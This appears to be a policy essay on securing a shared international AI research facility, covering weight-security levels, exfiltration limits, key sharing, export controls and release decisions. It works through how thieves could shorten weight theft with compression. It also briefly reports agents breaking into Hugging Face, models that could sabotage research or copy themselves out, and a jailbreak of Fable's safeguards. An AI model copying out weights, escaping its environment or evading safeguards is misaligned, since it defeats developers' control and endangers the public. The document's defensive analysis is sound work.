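RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the security scale that most later plans use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. The budgets in the table are rough figures from the International Center for Future Generations.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Attacker's budget | Some of the measures |
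| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Antivirus software; a second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million | Access to weights only in ways that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
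| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The scale is therefore useful for comparing plans, but a facility with every SL5 measure might still be unsafe.

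RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the top security level. A March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues aims to let developers reach it by 2028 or 2029, and concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as special buildings and chips. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel scale for research methods. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national American effort to reach SL5. If that effort succeeded, a facility in another country might have to ask the US government for the technology.

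It is hard to tell which security level developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker says that developers' levels are not public and that some weights are still on researchers' laptops. Anthropic limits outgoing traffic to guard against theft, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), but this one measure does not establish the company's level.

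### Asking questions instead of holding a copy

Many researchers can do their work without a copy of the model. At SL3, RAND would give them one of three kinds of access.

The most restrictive form of access lets users run only a set of approved functions. A user might send and receive text, while a trusted researcher could also adjust the model without seeing the weights. The security team has to examine each function carefully, because one that reveals even a single weight could be run repeatedly until it had revealed them all.

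RAND would also let some researchers run any program on a machine that holds the weights, but would strictly limit how much data could come out. Others could work freely with the weights in a sealed room if they carried no electronic storage in or out.

The Finnish researcher could begin with approved functions, since she is only asking the model questions. If she wanted to see what happens inside the model when it recognises a test, she would need to work under one of the other two sets of rules. According to RAND, much of the popular software for this work reads the weights directly and satisfies none of the three. The facility would therefore have to write new tools or give her a place in the sealed room.

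### How long it takes to copy a trillion weights

Limits on outgoing traffic are effective because model weights are far larger than most research results. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a building over its network, no attack can have stolen more than that over the network.

Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes. A trillion weights then fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about five and a half years at 1 gigabyte a day.

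A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the model shrinks to a quarter of its size and still works fairly well. The table also includes RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

| Precision | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 gigabyte a day | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 2,000 days | About 570 years |
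| 4 bits | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 500 days | About 143 years |

Even assuming 4 bits may overestimate how much data a thief must copy. A thief might need only part of the model, so RAND advises treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory. A 2-terabyte model would then count as 200 gigabytes, which would take 200 days to steal at a gigabyte a day. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a serious help to thieves and recommends strict upload limits.

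Defenders can use compression too. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a facility that compresses its models' answers can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without inconveniencing anyone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a design that goes further. The strongest model gives only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full text for the user.

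RAND suggests that at SL4 the data leaving in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights. For the 4-bit copy that is 25 gigabytes a year, or 68 megabytes a day, enough for roughly 11 million English words, or more than 50,000 for each of 200 researchers. A company with millions of customers would find it very hard to work within such a limit, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed so much about it. Some called traffic limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would badly harm legitimate users. A research facility has far fewer users and should find the limits easier to accept.

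A shared facility should probably limit how much data each country's employees can take out in total, as well as how much each person can. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each take out 1 gigabyte a month, and mentions 50 accounts as a possible maximum. At that rate, one thief would need almost 42 years to remove the 4-bit copy, while 50 working together would need ten months. All 50 are unlikely to conspire, but five employees who answer to the same government might, and they would need just over eight years.

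Traffic limits do much less to prevent distillation, which has sometimes needed only 1,000 answers. At 500 words each, those answers take up about 3 megabytes and could leave the facility in under eight hours at a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude, at the same length, would take about 11 years. The limit would therefore stop distillation on that scale, but the output check would have to catch smaller attempts.

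### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights on a disk, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip, and the chip runs only programs with an approved digital signature. It returns only the model's answer, so even the people who run the data centre cannot read the weights.

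A chip of this kind can also send a cryptographic proof of what it is and which software it is running. This is especially useful for a shared facility because officials in Helsinki or Tokyo could check that the machines were running the agreed programs without trusting the host's technicians.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. The hardware still has important gaps, according to Thiergart and colleagues. Some of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers of commercial systems do not claim to protect them against physical attacks on the chip. An attacker might also combine several individually approved programs to extract the weights.

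### Three keys out of five

Members could also lock the stored weights with a key that no government holds alone. Suppose there are five members, any three of them may unlock the weights, and the key is the number 42. A trusted machine chooses a random curve that has the value 42 at x = 0, for example 42 + 5x + 3x². It then gives each member the value at one point:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
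| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share | 50 | 64 | 84 | 110 | 142 |

The machine then erases the curve and the key. Three points are enough to recover a curve of this type, just as two are enough for a straight line. If members 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares, they can calculate the key as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. Any other three members can find the same number with different multipliers. Two members cannot, because many such curves pass through their two points and each gives a different key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two shares give no information about the key.

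Requiring three of the five shares balances the risk of theft against the risk of deadlock. Suppose, for illustration, that each member independently has a 10% chance of losing its share to a spy and a 10% chance of refusing consent. The spy then has about a 0.9% chance of collecting enough shares, and the chance of deadlock is the same. Requiring all five shares would make theft almost impossible, but the members would fail to agree 41% of the time.

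Thiergart and colleagues propose a simpler version for AI companies. Two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group, would have to approve important operations on the weights, and the company could enforce this by splitting a key between them. RAND would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights. Both plans share approval among a company's employees, and a shared facility would have to extend that approval to governments.

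Shared custody of the key protects the weights only while they are locked, and a model in daily use is unlocked most of the time. It is also hard to combine with RAND's version of confidential computing, in which the chip creates the key and never releases it, so the members have no key to divide. They could instead share the key that signs approved programs. That might give them more control, because they would decide what anyone could do with the weights as well as when.

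### Two tiers of secrecy

The International Center for Future Generations' European plan would divide research into two tiers. Most work would be in the lower tier, at SL1 or SL2, where companies and universities could take part fairly freely. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would hold models that had passed agreed danger thresholds, some work on cyber defence, and a unit that collects reports of AI risks and passes them to the authorities. Upper-tier employees would face SL4 checks, including occasional integrity tests. A government that wanted the upper tier's results would first have to show that its own computers were secure.

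In the later blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, the head of a new programme would spend three months refining the plan and defending it before the institution's leaders and independent experts. If they approved it, the leaders would assign the programme to a tier. Lower-tier programmes could usually spread across partner institutions, while upper-tier ones would almost always stay in-house, with very little outside collaboration.

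The tiers are a sensible way to keep ordinary research open, but the boundary between them is not always clear. The earlier plan gives interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as an example of lower-tier research. But researchers usually need the weights for this work, so anyone studying an upper-tier model would have to do it in the upper tier. A programme may also last five to seven years, and a harmless project could become dangerous in that time, so the reviews planned for each programme would have to cover its tier as well as its progress.

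The plan allows for a move to SL5 later, but this could be difficult, as Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. They would keep the weights in separate enclosures, each within one site, with no direct network connection between them. The European plan would link up to five campuses with very fast connections. At SL5, the facility probably could not train one model across all of them and might have to fit the whole training run on a single campus.

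### Staff who answer to several governments

Vetting can uncover debts, lies and hidden contacts. It works less well when a researcher has told the truth but her government later asks her for a favour, perhaps mentioning her family at home. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an attacker's chosen candidate hired.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A shared facility could get that help from several governments, but each would be vetting people it might later want to recruit. Two states could check each applicant, although many governments would be very reluctant to show another country their files.

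The two-person rule also needs adapting, because it relies on two employees being unlikely to conspire, and that is a less safe assumption if the same ministry sent both. The two people in a pair should come from different countries if the rules on nationality allow it.

The most reliable protection is to let very few people near the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own programs on the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 should work with them in the isolated room, and no more than 20 should be able to copy them. The European plan budgets for 3,000 staff, so under these limits most of them would have none of this access. If the facility had ten member countries, 20 permissions to copy would allow two per country, and governments would probably bargain over them as they do over senior jobs. For that reason, it might be better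 to give nobody a permanent right to copy.

### The host state's power over the site

The host country could cut off the facility's electricity, refuse visas to its staff or send in soldiers. RAND lists military takeover among the ways to steal weights. It also warns that most of its analysis assumes a foreign thief, and that an organisation is much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services use state power against it.

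Splitting the decryption key into shares would help, because soldiers who seized the disks would have only encrypted files unless they could get enough shares. The running chips are more vulnerable because they hold the weights in readable form, and a state laboratory could examine them at length. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that detect tampering and can respond by erasing sensitive data. The host could then destroy the model by tampering with the machines, unless the other members kept an encrypted copy in another country. Each extra copy would also have to be guarded.

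The countries that make the chips have a similar advantage even if the host is neutral, because a hidden weakness added during manufacture could bypass every other defence.

### Slower research and models that act on their own

Strict security also slows research down. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming next to the weights, so researchers could not change a line of code and immediately see the result. Every program would need testing and a signature. If approval took a day, an experiment that needed thirty attempts would take at least a month. Thiergart and colleagues would allow faster work with less thoroughly checked code in confined areas away from the weights, but the Finnish researcher could not study the model's internals there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to restrict travel, remote work and communication too. Good researchers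 can find jobs with fewer rules, so a very secure facility might lose them and fall behind.

The models themselves may also be a threat from inside. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the facility as a kind of insider, although their draft does not yet include measures specifically for this. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were acting well outside the environment they were meant to stay in. Traffic limits and signed programs can restrain both models and people, but background checks and the threat of prison can restrain only people.

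## Export controls on researchers, chips and models

A researcher who passes all of a facility's background checks may still need a government's permission to work there. That permission may well have to come from the US government, even if the site is in Europe, because American companies design most AI chips and train many of the leading models. The US rules for dual-use goods, the Export Administration Regulations, apply to an item wherever it is in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

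### How American law follows a chip abroad

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the user and the use. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of sensitive items and sets out which destinations require a licence for each. It added controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An item that needs no licence for its destination may still need one if the buyer is on BIS's Entity List of restricted organisations or wants the item for a use such as a missile programme.

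American export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. If a Swiss laboratory bought Nvidia chips and sold them to a Chinese university, American law would treat the sale as a re-export, and the laboratory would need the same licence Nvidia would need to ship the chips to China directly. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, but a "foreign direct product" rule covers chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. The controls also still apply to chips installed in a foreign server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

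Since November 2023, licence requirements for advanced chips have also depended on where the buyer is headquartered. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply these chips to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5". This group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply the Zurich office of a Beijing company.

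### Deemed exports

Under American law, an engineer in California who explains controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported them to China. This is called a deemed export. The rule covers "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item, and source code, the human-readable form of a program. Discussing controlled material or letting a foreign colleague see it on a screen can count as an export.

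The colleague's country is the one where she most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Someone born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and a permanent resident of the United States doesn't count as foreign. If the conversation takes place in Geneva instead of California, it is a deemed re-export, and broadly the same test applies.

According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long held that no export occurs when a foreigner uses software on an American server without being able to download it or receive its code. In 2009 BIS also advised that selling computing time was not subject to its rules. Much of the cloud industry relied on these opinions, and a research sandbox that only let people send questions to a model could have done the same.

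### What publication and fundamental research exclude

The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published technology or software, meaning technology or software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. The exclusion does not apply to results that a facility shares only with its members, because the rest of the public cannot get them.

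The exclusion for fundamental research exempts from export controls results that researchers intend to publish but have not published yet. It applies to work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily share widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The idea comes from a directive President Reagan issued in 1985 to keep university science open during the Cold War. The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled items used in it, so a controlled model remains subject to the rules when a professor studies it.

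A shared facility would have trouble qualifying for the exclusion. Its researchers would have agreed in advance to an output check that could stop them publishing on security grounds, and that kind of restriction removes the exclusion. Two colleagues discussing a controlled technique in the sandbox might then need a licence for a conversation they could have had freely at an open university. The exclusion can apply again once the reviewers clear the work, but the colleagues will usually have discussed the technique by then. CERN avoids the problem because its Convention requires it to publish.

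Technology that loses the exclusion needs a licence only if it is on the control list, or if its user or use is restricted.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

BIS added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of close allies. A companion rule extended the control to some weights produced outside the United States with American chips.

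Open weights were exempt because they counted as published. BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since there was little to gain from controlling them.

Under this rule, a company would have needed a licence to email the weights of a large closed model to one colleague at a Brazilian university, but not to post the same file on the internet for anyone to download. Exempting published material makes some sense for scientific papers, because secrecy achieves nothing once everybody has read them, and American law gives officials very little power to decide what people may publish. The case is weaker for model weights, which the recipient can use as a tool immediately, and this is one reason people disagree about open weights.

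A model's licence can also affect whether the publication exclusion applies. The exclusion concerns restrictions on sharing the file, whereas a clause that forbids unlawful surveillance restricts its use. A model would be hard to call published if the facility allowed downloads only by people in approved countries and forbade them to share the file.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the January rule on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That same month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, along with the entry for model weights. The United States now has no listed control written specifically for weights.

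### How the US government shut off two models in June 2026

The government controlled a model even without an enforced rule on weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific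 details of the security concern.

The government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level abilities. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic agreed that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. But *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling products over such narrow flaws would stop almost all new releases.

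If Anthropic's tests were sound, the flaw gave attackers very little they couldn't already get. But the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government published no evidence of its own that would let outsiders judge.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos again. They operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

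*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set in a letter seen by Reuters: Anthropic would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these conditions or if circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch".

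### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion, an American legal software company, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, and it said losing Fable had caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Legion argued in its complaint that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind BIS's rules, allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

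The argument deserved a hearing because Fable's customers had never received its weights or code. They sent questions and read answers, which BIS had for years not regarded as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls the directive the first known use of export control authority of its kind. Legion had little left to sue for once access returned, and it voluntarily dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court decided whether the government may forbid foreigners to use a model remotely.

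Unlike Anthropic, a shared facility would know the nationality of everyone inside, but this would not have helped it much. The directive applied to allies and rivals alike, so a facility outside the United States would have had to exclude nearly all its researchers. A facility that used an American model through the developer's servers would have lost access within hours. One that held the weights on its own machines could have kept the model running, but only by defying the government that controls its supply of chips.

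### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. Chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop these rentals. BIS (2026) credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

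Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule also covers chips already installed, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. A data-centre owner who takes on a large Chinese customer may therefore need an American licence for chips they already have.

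"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, close to the 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators have to add together the chips in linked data centres that share work.

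Data centres that were already above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Computing that companies use only to recommend products or content to customers is exempt. An exporter who can't get enough information about a data centre's customers must resolve the doubt before shipping.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The Commerce secretary can add other countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, so it might otherwise have been an attractive host for a shared facility, but a treaty organisation there would now need an American licence to buy advanced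 chips.

The legal basis for the November rule is uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer power over cloud computing, but Congress did not pass it. For this reason, WilmerHale doubts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that some past arrangements were already illegal, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

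A licence is possible because BIS will consider applications case by case. Since January 2026, it has also reviewed some direct chip sales to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It previously presumed it would refuse those sales.

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation applies mainly to things that leave the Union. A French laboratory can usually show a controlled design to a Chinese employee in Paris without a licence, but it needs one to email the design to Beijing. Putting the design on a server that people outside the Union can access also counts as an export. The regulation exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Most listed goods can move freely between member states, which makes a facility like EFAI, whose seven founders all belong to the Union,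 much simpler to run than one with members on several continents. The regulation had no entry for model weights when the Union adopted it.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 is closer to the American approach. It covers controlled items that a Chinese citizen or organisation provides to a foreigner, as well as goods that cross the border. A separate catalogue restricts exports of particular technologies. In 2020, while the US government was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the Chinese government added algorithms that recommend content to individual users. A Chinese researcher at a shared facility might therefore need Beijing's permission to explain her methods to foreign colleagues.

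### Two researchers log in from Switzerland

Suppose a facility near Geneva has 10,000 H100 chips and divides their use equally among ten members, including Canada and China. An American developer has given the facility the weights of a closed model. Two people log in. One is Canadian and works for a university in Toronto, and the other is Chinese and works for an AI company in Beijing.

| Test under US law | Canadian researcher | Chinese researcher |
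| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sent to Switzerland | No licence on the ground of destination | The same, because the chips stay in Switzerland |
| Restricted users | No licence unless her university is on the Entity List | A licence may be necessary if her company is on the Entity List |
| Large-scale computing for companies from D:5 countries | Does not apply | A licence is necessary if Chinese companies together get more than about 758 chips |
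| Sending questions to the model | Not an export on BIS's traditional view | Not an export on BIS's traditional view |
| Examining the weights | Probably a deemed re-export to Canada, but weights have no list entry of their own | Probably a deemed re-export to China, with the same gap in the list |
| A directive like that of June 2026 | Barred | Barred |

China's equal share, the computing power of 1,000 chips or about 15.8 million TPP, is over the threshold. If Chinese companies used all of it, the facility would need a licence or would have to cut their share to about 7.6% of its computing. Letting China use the whole machine one day in ten instead could put it further over the threshold, because TPP measures the size of a machine, not how long someone uses it.

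The answer might be different if the Chinese researcher worked for a university in China. Most law firms' summaries describe the rule as covering "companies", while Wiley Rein's uses "entity". A facility would be unwise to rely on that difference when deciding its membership without asking BIS. If she had left China to work for a university in Zurich, the headquarters test would no longer affect her, although her citizenship would still count for deemed re-exports.

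The gap in the list also gives less freedom than the table suggests. The Chinese researcher could probably examine the weights without a licence today, unless another entry covered them or her employer was a restricted user. But BIS can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item, and the American developer would very likely make its own restrictions a condition of handing over the weights. If the facility had trained the model itself in Switzerland, the United States would have less legal control over it. BIS has removed the companion rule that could cover weights trained abroad on American chips, though it still controls the chips.

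Employing Americans would create further obligations, because some US rules forbid American citizens to support certain military and chip-making work anywhere in the world. Swiss export controls would also apply when either researcher took a listed technology home.

### Whether immunity would help

A 1955 agreement with Switzerland protects CERN's premises from search and gives the organization immunity from Swiss courts. A treaty could give a shared AI facility in Switzerland similar protections. Swiss customs officers could not then inspect its servers without permission, and a Swiss court could not order it to hand over a model.

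An agreement with Switzerland would do little about American export law, because it does not bind the United States. It also gives no immunity to Nvidia or the American developer, which would both need to obtain any licence required before supplying the facility. If the facility broke the rules, BIS could stop its supply of chips without suing it, by refusing the next licence or putting the facility on the Entity List.

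Immunity in American courts is also limited. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that under American law international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. Employees usually have immunity only for their official work, so an American researcher who returned home could face prosecution if American prosecutors did not consider the work official.

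If the United States joined the facility, its government could solve most of the problem by granting an exception. American export rules already contain one for equipment the International Atomic Energy Agency needs for inspections, and another for the International Space Station. However, the November rule allows no exceptions to the data-centre control unless BIS expressly provides them, so the founders would have to negotiate one before they ordered the chips. They would also want it in the treaty, because BIS could withdraw an exception that existed only in its own regulations.

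## Deciding which results and models may leave the facility

Even where export law allows a transfer, the facility's members have to decide whether to make it. Reviewers at the output check can handle a chart or a short program by themselves. A board of the member states would have to decide larger cases, such as a new training method or a whole model.

### Six kinds of release

The table starts with the release that is easiest to take back.

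| What leaves | What the recipient gains | What the facility can still withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access by query | Answers from the model | Future access, but not the answers it has already given |
| Weights for vetted users | A copy to run privately, take apart and retrain | Permission to use the copy, and future versions; it cannot be sure that every copy is gone |
| An evaluation tool | A way to measure a model's abilities or faults | Only the test questions it kept back |
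| A safety method | Better-behaved models, and sometimes more useful ones | Nothing, though it can publish corrections |
| A paper | Findings, and often enough detail to repeat the work | Nothing, though it can publish corrections |
| Weights for everyone | A full copy, with nobody watching how they use it | Nothing |

A facility can't recall papers or model weights once they are published. But most papers give a reader much less power than weights do, so the board could release most of them quickly. Papers about unrepaired software flaws are an exception. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A facility that finds such flaws should publish the details only after users have installed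 the fix.

The facility could publish an evaluation tool's software and some harmless sample questions while keeping the sensitive tests on its own servers. It could also replace the questions in those tests from time to time, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

Each vetted user who receives the weights adds to the risk of theft. If ten universities held copies, each with the invented 5% yearly risk used earlier for national projects, and thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 40%. The board should therefore ask each applicant why query access with a few extra functions would not be enough.

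### The test of added risk

The added risk of a release is the harm people could do with it, minus the harm they could do with what is already available. A dangerous model can add little risk if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. The US government applied a crude version of this test in its 2025 rule on model weights by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one.

The result depends heavily on how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, compared with its estimate of three months in October 2025. Comparisons of single models are much rougher. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the margin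 of error for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

A facility that published a model only as capable as the best open one would add little risk. If it published a model as capable as the best closed ones, the public would get that level of ability about four months early, based on the average lag between closed and open models.

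Those four months matter most when defenders can act quickly. Suppose that hospitals need nine months to repair the flaws a new model can find, and start work when the closed version appears. Attackers have five months to use the flaws if open models catch up after four months, and nine if the facility publishes at once. If the repairs take only three months, attackers have no time under the usual delay and three months under immediate publication. A defence against a new pathogen might take years, so a four-month delay hardly changes how long people remain at risk. The harder question in that case is whether anyone should publish a model that poses this risk, which the test of added risk does not settle.

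The test can also mislead a board. A model that matches the best open one overall could still be well ahead in biology, so the board should compare models one ability at a time. A model that is no more capable could still add risk if it were much cheaper to run. If the board approved any model less than a month ahead of the best open one, four releases in quick succession could each pass and together bring open models up to the closed frontier. The board could avoid this by leaving the facility's own earlier models out of the comparison.

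### The gap on cyber tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

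AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has only a few such networks, and they lack the active defenders that an attacker would meet in a well-protected company. The testers covered only cyber skills and made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so they may have slightly underestimated these models. AISI does not treat the narrower gap as a forecast, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

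That caution seems right so far. Epoch AI's cyber figure for October was six to seven months. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. A board that applied the general four-month figure to a model with strong cyber skills would probably underestimate what it was giving away.

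### Whether safeguards survive a download

A developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't apply to people who download its model. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI confirms that this training is often easy to undo. Recent open models refused few of the AISI testers' requests, and the testers got past those refusals with little difficulty.

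Peter Garraghan says that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. His company, Mindgard, sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to sound worried, but CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also counts more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the usual name for such versions. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to their own needs, and standard tests often missed the change.

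Better safeguards may come. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called research by Anthropic and AE Studio on "modular training strategies" promising. AISI thinks that combining several measures could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. Until someone shows that a safeguard lasts, a board should assume that people outside the facility will soon use the model without its refusals. Evaluators should test the model with its refusals removed, and again after deliberately retraining it for harmful work.

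### What openness is good for

Open release allows independent scrutiny, and some of AISI's safety research depends on it. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no supplier can change or retire a model that users have built on. That protection would have helped the foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026.

Open models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did worse on that test, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but its price would let a university in a poor country do a great deal of work it couldn't otherwise afford. *Beyond the Binary* mentions a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America on the code-sharing site GitHub, but acknowledges that direct evidence of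 the economic benefits of advanced open models is limited.

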